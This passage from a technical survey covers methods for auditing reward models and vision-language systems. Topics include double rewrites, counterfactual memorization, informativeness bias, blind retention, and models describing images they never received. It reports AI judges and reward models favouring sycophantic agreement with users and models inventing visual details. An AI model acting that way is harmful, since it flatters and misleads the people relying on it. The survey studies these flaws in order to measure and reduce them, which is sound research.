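Comparing the average scores of existing responses with and without a feature can mislead, because features tend to occur together. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which the most negative responses also have the most typos. A reward model that penalises only typos would then appear to penalise negative sentiment.

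### Why an edit needs a second rewrite

Testers usually have a language model make the edits, and it often changes more than they asked for. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever feature it is asked to change.

Suppose a reward model adds 2 points for positive sentiment and 1 point for correct spelling. A positive review full of typos scores 2. GPT-4o rewrites it to be negative and fixes the spelling, so the new version scores 1. Positive sentiment now appears to be worth only 1 point. The solution in *RATE* is to rewrite the negative version to be positive again. This third version also has correct spelling, so it scores 3, and the difference between the two rewrites is the correct 2 points. If $\text{Re}(y,1)$ adds the feature to a response and $\text{Re}(y,0)$ removes it, the estimate for a response that starts with the feature is

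$$\hat e(x) = r\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x, \text{Re}(y,0)\big).$$

The proof that this works on average assumes that the unintended changes are equally likely in both directions, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the intended change. The first assumption fails if, for example, the rewriter adds headings when it makes a response vaguer and removes them when it makes a response more specific. The two rewrites then differ in both vagueness and headings, and a third or fourth rewrite wouldn't help.

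### Length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used double rewrites to test five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to have more of the feature, and then rewrote that version to have less. The two rewrites of each answer formed a test pair, which three people judged.

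Let $m_i$ be 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the feature in pair $i$, and 0 otherwise. Let $h_i$ be the same for the majority of the annotators. The two measures are

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i, \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|.$$

Skew is how often the model picks the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people.

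Four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset disagreed with people on 39.4% of the pairs. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people also strongly preferred it, and disagreement was only about 15%. Three general language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

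Reward models and people disagreed on more than 50% of pairs for both jargon and vagueness. If a model's choices on jargon were independent of people's, the two rates above would produce disagreement on 48.5% of pairs. So the reward models favor jargon more often than people do, and their choices also seem unrelated to which answers people think it improves.

The human votes are an unreliable standard for some features. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement on a scale where a unanimous vote counts as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Three annotators who chose at random and never picked a tie would average 75%. The real annotators averaged 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, so a model's disagreement with the majority on those features is little evidence that the model is wrong. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the annotators for that feature were three of the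 paper's authors, who knew the purpose of the study.

The vagueness edits also seem the least successful at changing only the intended feature. In the published example, the vague answer is a series of labelled points and the specific one is continuous prose, so some of the apparent preference for vagueness may come from the reward models' strong preference for structure.

### How much the training data explains

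Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the same features in 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs. When only one response was structured, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. On the edited pairs, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers conclude that the reward models may exaggerate slight imbalances in their training data.

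The two imbalances don't support this very well. The reward models favour structure more than the training labels did, but the people who judged the edited pairs agreed with the models. For jargon, the reward models' 47.5% is below the 54.4% in the training data. The larger discrepancy is between the training labels and the new annotators, perhaps because jargon in ordinary responses often comes with expertise, whereas GPT-4o added it to answers that were fine without it.

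They then took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, added it to the rejected response, kept the label, and retrained the reward models on these new pairs. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the change in disagreement.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
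| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. In the new pairs, the losing response always has the feature, so a reward model can fit them by learning to always penalize it. That would replace one context-independent preference with its opposite. This may have happened with structure, since the reward models' skew matched people's before the retraining and was 10 points lower afterwards.

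### Counterfactual memorization

A more direct way to study the influence of training data is to vary which pairs the reward model trains on. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, did this to measure *counterfactual memorization*, which is a reward model's accuracy on a pair when the pair was in its training data minus its accuracy when the pair was held out. As accuracy, they use the average Bradley-Terry probability of the preferred response:

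$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l) \mid \text{in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l) \mid \text{held out}\big].$$

If a pair gets 0.95 when it is in training and 0.90 when it is held out, the model has learned a general rule that covers it. If it gets 0.90 in training and 0.30 when held out, the general rule gives the wrong answer and the model has memorised an exception.

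For each of two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, they trained a reward model on each of 25 subsets. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets, and all of one user's pairs were in the same subsets. PRISM has 57,900 pairs with responses from 21 language models. Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs, all with responses from a single model.

To learn which features correlate with memorization, they described each pair of responses by their differences in 84 features, plus information about the users and the models. They trained a small neural network to predict the memorization scores from these inputs, then used Shapley values to estimate how much each feature contributed to each prediction.

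In PRISM, the strongest determinant was which language model wrote each response. Its average contribution was 0.45, compared with 0.25 for how strongly the user preferred the winner and 0.20 for length and complexity. The reward models favoured responses from some language models, generally the ones users also liked. When such a response lost, the reward models did much worse on held-out pairs but only moderately worse on pairs they had trained on. Similarly, they generally preferred longer responses and memorised the pairs where a short one won.

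As in the EmoPrefer audit, this isn't necessarily a shortcut, because some language models write better responses. Which factor is strongest also depends on the measure. Used alone, model identity explained only 2% of the variation in counterfactual memorization, while the strength of the user's preference explained 21%.

The experiment has other limits. The reward models had only one billion parameters. A smaller run with three billion gave very similar results, but Verhoeven and colleagues draw no conclusions about models above ten billion. The held-out figure for each pair is noisy because it comes from just five reward models. Together, the features explained only 39% of the variation in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment. The analysis is a regression on existing responses, so it can show which features are associated with memorization but not whether they cause it. Because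 the prompt was always present, the results don't show whether a reward model remembered a pair by its responses or by its prompt.

### More informative answers that contradict the image

A preference for a feature of the response can outweigh evidence in the context. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about the name of a park in a photo. One answer says that the photo doesn't show the name. The other gives a name and falsely claims that it is written on a bench. A vision-language judge chose the second answer, although when the same model answered the question itself, it correctly said that the name wasn't visible.

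They call this *informativeness bias*. To measure it, they had GPT-4o decide, without the image, which of two answers adds more explanation, facts or context. Its decisions matched people's on 91% and 94% of samples from two benchmarks. The bias is the judge's accuracy when the more informative answer is right minus its accuracy when that answer is wrong. The table below shows the results on the benchmark MLLM-as-a-Judge, in percent, with a correction method called BIRCH in the last column.

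| Judge | Informative answer right | Informative answer wrong | Bias | Informative answer wrong, with BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 50.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 46.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 52.0 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 44.4 |

The more informative answer is correct in 68% of these pairs, which makes the problem hard to see from accuracy alone. Always picking that answer would be slightly more accurate than GPT-4o, which scored 66.5%. Deleting the image changed the judges' accuracy by less than three points, much as it did for the reward models with text-only shortcuts.

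Some of the gap may have other causes. People usually have a reason for rejecting the more informative answer, such as an error that can be seen only by checking the image. A judge that can't make out the relevant detail will miss the error even if it has no bias. Zou and colleagues argue that the judges often do recognise the conflict, but they give examples rather than measuring how often this happens. When GPT-4o first wrote its own answer and used it as a reference, its accuracy on these pairs rose only from 26.3% to 31.8%. Zou and colleagues also corrected benchmark labels they considered wrong, which would have been better done by people who didn't know the hypothesis.

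Length explains part of the bias. When Zou and colleagues padded the shorter answer until both were about equally long, GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points. But the padding was repetitive and wordy, which could have made the less informative answer worse, so 44.6 may overestimate the remaining bias.

With BIRCH, the judge first corrects both answers against the image and merges them, then compares each original answer with the merged version. This raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy to 75.8%, but no judge in the table did much better than guessing when the more informative answer was wrong.

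### Biases that persist in strong reward models

Developers have known about some of these preferences for years and have tried to train them away. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) checked the results on five reward models. Four were at or near the state of the art, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

The test for length paired an incorrect solution to a school maths problem with either a concise or a wordy correct one. The older model picked the correct solution more often when it was wordy. Several newer models did the reverse, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution to a wordy correct one. Their developers had selected training data to discourage verbosity, and seem to have overcorrected.

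All five models also penalised answers that expressed doubt. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. In multiple-choice questions, the position of the correct option affected the score.

The researchers tried to remove each bias with a simple change inside the reward model. They averaged the network's final internal state, $h$, over examples with the feature and over examples without it, and scaled the difference to a direction $p$ of length 1. They then deleted the part of $h$ that lies along $p$. If the last layer is linear, so that $r = w \cdot h + c$, the new score is

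$$r_{\text{new}} = r - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h).$$

The change therefore subtracts a fixed multiple of how strongly the feature shows up in $h$. It reduced the biases for length, doubt and position in most of the models. With all three corrections, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. But because the multiple is the same in every context, the correction also weakens the preference for a feature on prompts where that feature is useful.

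Two biases resisted this treatment. One is a preference for responses in the style of particular language models. Its correlation with the reward averaged about 0.1, but the magnitude was between 0.2 and 0.4 for some models. The other is a preference for responses that agree with the user. On questions that a reward model could already answer, adding a wrong suggestion to the user's message made it prefer the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. The reward model is using the context here, though badly, because the same answer loses when the prompt contains no suggestion. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with right ones.

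### Searching for features that nobody listed

All these tests begin with a feature that somebody already suspected. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated the search for new ones:

1. A language model reads several responses to the same prompt along with their scores, and proposes features that the high-scoring ones share.
2. Another language model adds each feature to a set of responses, changing as little else as possible. The researchers record the average effect on the reward and how often Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stands in for human judgement, prefers the edited version.
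3. The features that the reward model likes and Claude dislikes go to a language model, which proposes variations. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat.
4. The survivors face new prompts, with three different language models making the edits.

They ran this on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B with 20 topics of conversation. The search produced 17 candidate features, and ten passed the final test. For example, when users asked about made-up events, the reward model gave higher scores to responses with an invented quotation from an official. When users asked for political opinions, it gave higher scores to responses with three spaces between words. The search reached this odd feature after one sampled response happened to contain a typo, which led it through typos, repeated words and extra spacing.

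Comparing the three editors helps check whether an effect comes from the named feature. One candidate was long bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos. It raised the score by 6.37 points when GPT-5 mini made the edit, but by only 0.27 and 0.99 when the other two did. Most of the 6.37 must come from something specific to GPT-5 mini's edits, and the candidate failed the test.

Claude's taste is another source of error. One of the ten biases is a preference for suggesting that the user see a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing them distress. Claude usually preferred the response without this advice, but many people would want it.

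### Crossing the edit with a context swap

The effect of an edit can vary greatly between contexts. Wang and colleagues found that list formatting barely changed the average score across a broad mixture of prompts (0.02 points) but added 2.30 points when users wanted a how-to guide. That preference seems suitable, since lists are good for instructions.

Triple spaces raised the score by 2.37 points for conspiracy theories and lowered it by 3.68 for workplace emails. The average effect across the 20 topics was only 0.07 points, so pooling them would have hidden these effects. No topic calls for triple spaces, so this dependence on context doesn't show good judgement. However, the topics differed in both their prompts and their responses, and either could have caused the difference in scores.

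A tester can separate the fixed part of a preference from the part that depends on context by scoring the same edited pair in more than one context. In the example of the child and the specialist, the edit could add jargon to a plain answer. The edit's effect under each prompt is the reward gap between the two answers. The average of the two effects gives the fixed part, and half the difference between them gives the context part.

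The table compares three invented reward models with the people from the earlier example, 80% of whom prefer the jargon for the specialist and 20% for the child.

| | Specialist | Child | Fixed part | Context part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.4 | −1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Suitable preference | 1.4 | −1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Fixed habit | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Habit with some adjustment | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

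All three reward models look the same under the specialist's prompt, and all three match people there. Only the child's prompt tells them apart.

Crossing also keeps unintended edits from distorting the context part, as long as those edits change the score by the same amount in both contexts. Suppose the rewriter corrects typos while adding the jargon, and the reward model gives 1 point for the corrections under both prompts. Both effects then rise by 1, so the fixed part rises by 1 and the context part doesn't change. A tester who wants only the context part can therefore use a single rewrite, but measuring the fixed part still requires the second one.

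The same design would improve the test of informativeness bias, which compares accuracy on two different sets of pairs. A tester could keep both answers about the park and use two photos, one with the name on the bench and one without. The answer that gives the name should win with the first photo and lose with the second. A judge that chooses it both times either can't read the bench or gives the writing too little weight. The tester could find out which by asking the judge to read the bench.

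## Whether a trained model still uses its context when it writes

A generator can still use its context after training on a reward that doesn't depend on that context, so a tester has to look at what the generator writes. Most research on this question concerns images, which are easy to remove or replace without changing the text of the prompt.

### Language priors and balanced image pairs

The problem predates preference training. In the mid-2010s, researchers trained networks to answer questions about photographs and found that the networks often did well using only the question. If most bananas in the training photos are yellow, a network can answer "yellow" to any question about a banana's colour. Such regularities became known as *language priors*.

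In 2017, Goyal and colleagues responded in *Making the V in VQA Matter* with a balanced dataset that pairs each question with two similar images that require different answers. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer both times, so it can be right for at most one image in each pair.

Testers still use balanced pairs. *Same Reward, Different Skills*, an October 2026 study of reinforcement learning on questions about images, includes 600 pairs of plots in which one named point moves and the question about its coordinate stays the same. *Pair accuracy* is the fraction of pairs for which the model answers correctly for both plots, and is the generator's equivalent of the reversal rate. Before reinforcement learning, the open models Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 45.5% and 76.8%.

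### Preference training with the images removed

The term *unconditional preference* comes from *MDPO*, in which Wang and colleagues asked why DPO gave inconsistent results on models that take images. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs about images, and a second copy on the same pairs without the images. The second copy did about as well as the first, or slightly better, on MMHalBench, a set of questions about images whose answers GPT-4 grades from 0 to 6.

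They concluded that DPO may neglect the image and learn a preference that depends only on the text. But ordinary DPO had raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was little improvement that could have come from the images. The result fits the finding that reward models trained without images judge familiar preference pairs almost as well as models trained with images.

Their remedy adds a second comparison in which the response stays fixed and the image varies. Let $m$ be the original image, $m'$ a random crop that leaves out much of the relevant content, $q$ the question and $y_w$ the chosen response. With $s$ again standing for DPO's implicit reward, the image-contrast loss is

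$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s(m,q,y_w) - s(m',q,y_w)\big)\big].$$

Since both terms contain the same response, a preference for length or formatting cancels. The full method also has an *anchor*, a third loss that pushes the model to give the chosen response a higher probability than the reference model does. Ordinary DPO can widen the gap between two responses while making both less probable. The table shows what each addition contributed for the 3B model.

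| Training | MMHalBench score | Share of answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% |
| DPO and image contrast | 2.50 | 48% |
| All three | 2.96 | 42% |

The image contrast helps more than the anchor, but neither helps much alone. Their separate gains over DPO add up to 0.30, less than half of the 0.68 gained by using both. For the larger LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the full method scored 2.39, compared with 2.14 for DPO and 2.19 for the untrained model.

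About half of the 3B model's gain over DPO came from one of the benchmark's eight categories, questions that assume something false about the image, where the score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. The model may now check the image, or it may just be more likely to reject a question's assumption whatever the image shows. On another benchmark, its descriptions mentioned fewer of the objects actually present (67.4% against 74.1%), which suggests that at least some of the change was caution. Asking the same questions about images where the assumption is true would separate the two explanations.

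### Objections to the image contrast

Two later papers object to the derivation of this loss. The term $\beta\log Z$ in DPO's reward cancels only when both rewards share a context. In the image contrast the contexts differ, so the true reward gap is

$$s(m,q,y_w) - s(m',q,y_w) + \beta\log\frac{Z(m,q)}{Z(m',q)}.$$

*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) criticises earlier methods for dropping the last term without justification. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) adds that leaving it out shifts the decision boundary by an arbitrary amount for each training example.

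This matters if the loss is supposed to recover a reward function, but not if it is only a way to make a response more probable with the right image. The loss also has a practical weakness, because a model can satisfy it without the image ever affecting which description the model prefers. For example, a model might always prefer the more cautious of two descriptions and also make both less probable when the image is a meaningless crop. The preference for caution satisfies the ordinary DPO loss, and the drop in probability satisfies the image contrast.

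A symmetrical version fixes this problem. It adds a second response $y'$ that is right for the second image, and requires $y_w$ to gain from $m$ and $y'$ to gain from $m'$. A model that merely makes all descriptions more probable with one of the images will fail half of the comparison. The two missing terms also have opposite signs here, so they would cancel if the two gaps were added inside one loss.

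Other researchers have disputed the results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the RLHF-V preference data. Plain DPO scored 3.29 on MMHalBench with a hallucination rate of 37.5%, while MDPO scored 2.99 with a rate of 49.8%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MDPO scored higher, at 5.01 to DPO's 4.92. Their own method, which contrasts the right image with three wrong ones, scored 3.51 on LLaVA, or 3.42 when they chose the wrong images at random.

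So the image contrast isn't reliably better than plain DPO, and its value seems to depend on the data, the model and the choice of wrong images. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. None of these scores shows whether plain DPO taught LLaVA to use the image, since a model can hallucinate less by learning which claims are usually false.

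### Chance-corrected blind retention

One way to measure how much a trained model depends on the image is to test it without the image and see how much of its accuracy remains. *Blind retention* is the share of accuracy that remains, corrected for guessing as described earlier. The table gives the results from *Same Reward, Different Skills* for Qwen2.5-VL-3B before reinforcement learning, on multiple-choice questions. Accuracies are in percent.

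| Benchmark | With image | Without | Guessing | Raw ratio | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 46.5 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| BLINK | 49.3 | 40.9 | 37.7 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MMMU | 50.6 | 41.3 | 26.3 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMVP | 66.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| MMStar | 55.4 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

MathVerse and BLINK have similar raw ratios, but BLINK has few answer options per question, so guessing accounts for most of the accuracy that remains without the image. Corrected retention is imprecise when accuracy with the image is close to chance, and the 95% interval for BLINK runs from 0.09 to 0.45. Corrected retention also depends on the assumed guessing accuracy. For HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions, it is 0.79 if guessing accuracy is assumed to be zero and −0.26 if it is assumed to be 50%.

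High retention can mean that the questions can be answered from their text alone, that the model uses images poorly, or both. The same model scores differently on different benchmarks, so retention depends on the benchmark as well as the model.

### Answers about images that aren't there

Models can describe images they were never given. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, averaged across 20 categories. With extra instructions of the kind evaluators commonly add, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of several kinds of missing medical image, and it named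 diseases much more often than it reported a normal result.

Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a *mirage*. It is a serious failure if an upload breaks in a hospital, but a model that invents an X-ray when none arrives might still read every X-ray it receives correctly.

Their benchmark results are more direct evidence of whether models use their context. Without the images, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks. These raw ratios fall considerably after correcting for guessing. Based on the published counts for three of the benchmarks (two with five answer options and one with four), Gemini 3 Pro kept 47% to 55% of its accuracy before the correction and 25% to 35% after it. GPT-5.1 kept 63% to 71% before and 45% to 57% after.

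To find questions that don't need the image, testers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 was less accurate under this instruction than when the image was missing but the prompt didn't say so. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model exploits hidden patterns in the benchmarks when it isn't told to guess, though the instruction could also have made it answer less carefully. Either way, this check may miss some questions that a model can answer without the image.

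One proposal is to discard every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. This removed 74% to 77% of the questions in the three benchmarks. However, if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. The filter therefore discards many questions because of lucky guesses, and it tends to keep those whose wording points to a wrong answer. On the remaining questions in the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing.

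Results are very different on a benchmark with open-ended questions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer things that an image or video implies without showing, such as why a person stops running after a bus. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 25 models tested, scored 53.6% with the media and 6.6% without. It passed only 4 of the 522 tasks on all three blind attempts. Its blind passes were mostly on questions with two possible answers, where it picked one and invented details to support it. So this frontier model does produce mirages, but nearly all of its success on the benchmark depends on what it is shown.

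It is harder to tell whether a model used its context for a single answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels an answer as mirage-like by comparing it with the answer the model gives without the image, then tests whether the model's internal states predict the label. This is a reasonable proxy, but a model can give the same answer twice for different reasons. If it says that a banana is yellow with and without the photo, it may still have used the photo when it had one.

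Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain mirages by the ordinary training loss for answering questions. The best model that ignores the image has a loss higher than that of the best model overall by exactly

$$I(A;V\mid Q),$$

the information that the image $V$ adds about the answer $A$ once the question $Q$ is known. If the question nearly settles the answer, ignoring the image costs almost nothing. Training data also rarely includes missing or mismatched images, so nothing teaches the model what to do with one.

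They therefore trained models on each question four times, with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of a different kind. The correct response to the last three was to decline. Across 15 training runs on ten base models, the mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. But the models also declined some valid questions, and for one base model this refusal rate ranged from 3.5% to 25% across runs.

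The remaining mirages occurred mostly with wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's scan. A model most needs the details of the image in these cases, since in the others it only has to recognise a blank square or an unrelated photo. The researchers had also proved that a model that ignores images cannot be optimal when training contrasts right and wrong images. But when they trained with that contrast alone, as a diagnostic, the mirage rate stayed close to its original level.

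### What changes between checkpoints

The claim that a model has *stopped* using its context is about a change, so a test after training can't establish it. The tester has to run the same test before preference training, at several points during it and afterwards. For the checkpoint at step $t$, let

$$U_t = a_{\text{context}}(t) - a_{\text{blind}}(t).$$

If $U_t$ falls, the context contributes less to accuracy than before, which can happen even while accuracy rises. For example, a model that goes from 60% with images and 40% without to 70% and 65% has improved, but the images' contribution has fallen from 20 points to 5. The model may still use the image but have also learned to reach the same answers without it, so pairs that require different answers are a useful second test.

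The most thorough experiment of this kind used reinforcement learning on correct answers, not preferences. *Same Reward, Different Skills* trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems for 100 steps, with different inputs in place of the diagram. Before training, the model scored 17.5% with the real diagram and 6.8% with no image. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Diagram in training | Gain when tested with real diagram | Gain when tested with no image |
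|---|---|---|
| Real | +23.8 | +3.6 |
| Caption | +17.1 | +3.7 |
| None | +13.7 | +4.4 |
| Grey canvas | +12.5 | +3.2 |

Models trained without diagrams recovered more than half of the gain, but only when they were given diagrams in testing. Learning to write answers in a readable format doesn't explain this, because the share was about the same on questions where the original model's answer was already readable. Training without images therefore didn't teach these models to ignore images. This weakens the conclusion from the no-image control in *MDPO*, since the model trained without images may still use them as much as before.

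Longer training had a different effect. In two runs of 400 steps with real diagrams, accuracy on the geometry benchmark rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%. Pair accuracy on the plots with a moving point rose slightly from 45.5% at first, but was below that level from step 200 onward and ended at 40.7% and 41.3%. Testing only up to step 100 would have suggested that training helped the model read plots. These runs also differed from the shorter ones in several other ways, including a trainable vision encoder, so the extra steps may not be the only cause.

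The choice of training task matters. Training the 7B model to find points from a description, such as the lowest point in a crowded plot, and give their coordinates raised its accuracy on new plots from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on grey canvases gave essentially no gain over the 30 steps it ran. Adding a caption that often contained the answer reduced the gain at 30 steps from 32.3 to 12.0 points. The reward was the same, but the model could now earn it without searching the image.

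Comparisons of models before and after preference training are fewer, and their results are mixed. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) reports the largest change, in a model that classified people as cognitively normal or in decline. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to stop referring to MRI findings it had no evidence for. Its score with text alone rose from 0.153 to 0.459, while its score with all inputs fell from 0.723 to 0.477. The gain from the additional inputs therefore fell from 0.570 to 0.018.

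The model may never have used its images much, even though it appears to have stopped using them. The same study found that merely mentioning an MRI in the prompt affected predictions, and it suggests that the high score before training may be linked to this effect. Preference training could then have removed the model's reaction to the mention of an MRI.

In *Lightweight Adaptation of General-Purpose VLMs for Multispectral and SAR Image Understanding* (2026), two annotators judged 120 descriptions of satellite image patches without knowing which model wrote them or whether it had been given the image. They rated 89.3% of descriptions physically plausible when the model had the image and 32.1% when it didn't. The figures were identical before and after DPO. This is good evidence that DPO didn't greatly reduce the model's use of the image, but DPO also raised the rate of exactly correct labels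 by only 1.2 points, so it may not have changed the model much at all.

A third comparison put images and text in conflict. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly followed the text with one ordering of the evidence and mostly followed the image with the other. DPO on 1,834 pairs made the model follow misleading images less often overall, but it only slightly reduced the preference for images in the second ordering and strengthened the already large preference for text in the first. A single average would have made this look like an improvement.

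Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, compared a LLaVA model's internal states for original images and for copies with the important content masked. The two sets largely overlapped both before and after DPO, so DPO doesn't seem to have created the problem. Overlap is weak evidence that the answers don't depend on the image, though, because a small difference in the internal state can change a word. Their formula for splitting a preference is more useful for comparing checkpoints:

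$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid q,m)}{\pi(y_l\mid q,m)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid q)}{\pi(y_l\mid q)}}_{\text{text}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid q,m)}{\pi(y_w\mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid q,m)}{\pi(y_l\mid q)}}_{\text{image}}.$$

If training raises only the first part, the model has learned a preference between the responses that doesn't depend on the image.

### A measure that already contains the comparison

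In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how much adding a helpful caption to an image and a question increases the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected responses. They call this increase the *contextual preference gain*. For DPO, SimPO and RDPO, three related training methods, the gains clustered near zero. They concluded that the learned preferences do not depend on the context.

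The formula doesn't support such a strong conclusion for DPO. Let $L(x)$ be the log-odds of writing the chosen response rather than the rejected one, and let $x$ and $x'$ be the inputs with and without the caption. Since DPO's implicit reward is measured relative to the reference model, the gain equals

$$\beta\Big(\big[L_\theta(x) - L_\theta(x')\big] - \big[L_{\text{ref}}(x) - L_{\text{ref}}(x')\big]\Big).$$

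The gain is the caption's influence on the trained model minus its influence on the reference model. If the caption makes the correct response ten times as likely, relative to the wrong one, both before and after training, the gain is zero even though the model relies heavily on the caption. A gain near zero means training left the caption's influence about the same, and a negative gain means training weakened it.

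Read this way, the measure works well for comparing checkpoints. Ko and colleagues tracked it throughout DPO on data with captions and found that it stayed near or slightly below zero, so training did not teach the model to rely more on captions. That may be harmless, since the model always had the image too and could mention a bus stop it saw there without needing the caption.

They then added two losses, one that rewards a larger gain and one that keeps the preference correct when the caption is missing. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the share of responses with invented objects fell from 2.5% to 1.6% on one benchmark. The first loss alone had raised it to 3.5%, so greater sensitivity to captions can't by itself explain the improvement.

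Comparisons of this kind seem to be rarer for text models given documents. Ko and colleagues ran a small text-only experiment, but they removed the user's whole question and reported only the quality of ordinary chat responses. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 24.1% to 25.9%, but this doesn't measure whether a model uses a document. A better test would be to ask the same question about a passage and a copy with the crucial fact changed, and record pair accuracy at each checkpoint.

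### Why attention weights are weak evidence

It is tempting to avoid all these extra runs and look inside the model. At each layer, a language model updates a token by taking a weighted average of information from the tokens it can attend to. If the weights are $\alpha_i$ and the information is $v_i$, the result is

$$o = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i.$$

The weight on an image token gives only its share of the average. Researchers often plot these weights to show what the model is using, but a token's effect also depends on $v_i$ and on what later layers do with the result. If image tokens get 60% of the weight but carry nearly the same information for every image, changing the image has little effect. Image tokens with only 4% of the weight can still decide the answer if they carry the information that distinguishes a cat from a dog.

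Low weights in later layers can also mislead because text tokens may already have absorbed what they need from the image. In *The Cost of Language*, Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) sorted the model's internal representations into 256 clusters and replaced each image token with the centre of its cluster, which removes fine detail. In an exploratory test, this lowered accuracy by 22 points when done right after the vision encoder, but by only 2 points at layer 16. The early drop shows that the model needed that detail, even though removing it later had little effect.

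Across seven models, the same replacement lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points for image tokens and 25.9 points for the text after the image. Paruchuri and colleagues do not take this as proof that the models rely on language at the expense of vision, because the text includes the question and the answer options, and they altered the two kinds of token at different layers. They also found different patterns in models with different kinds of preference training, but those models also differ in architecture and data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

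In one example, blurring the text raised the image's share of attention at one layer from 3.6% to 11.1%. Attention weights sum to one, so the image's share can rise just because the text receives less. The tester still has to change the image to find out whether the answer depends on it.
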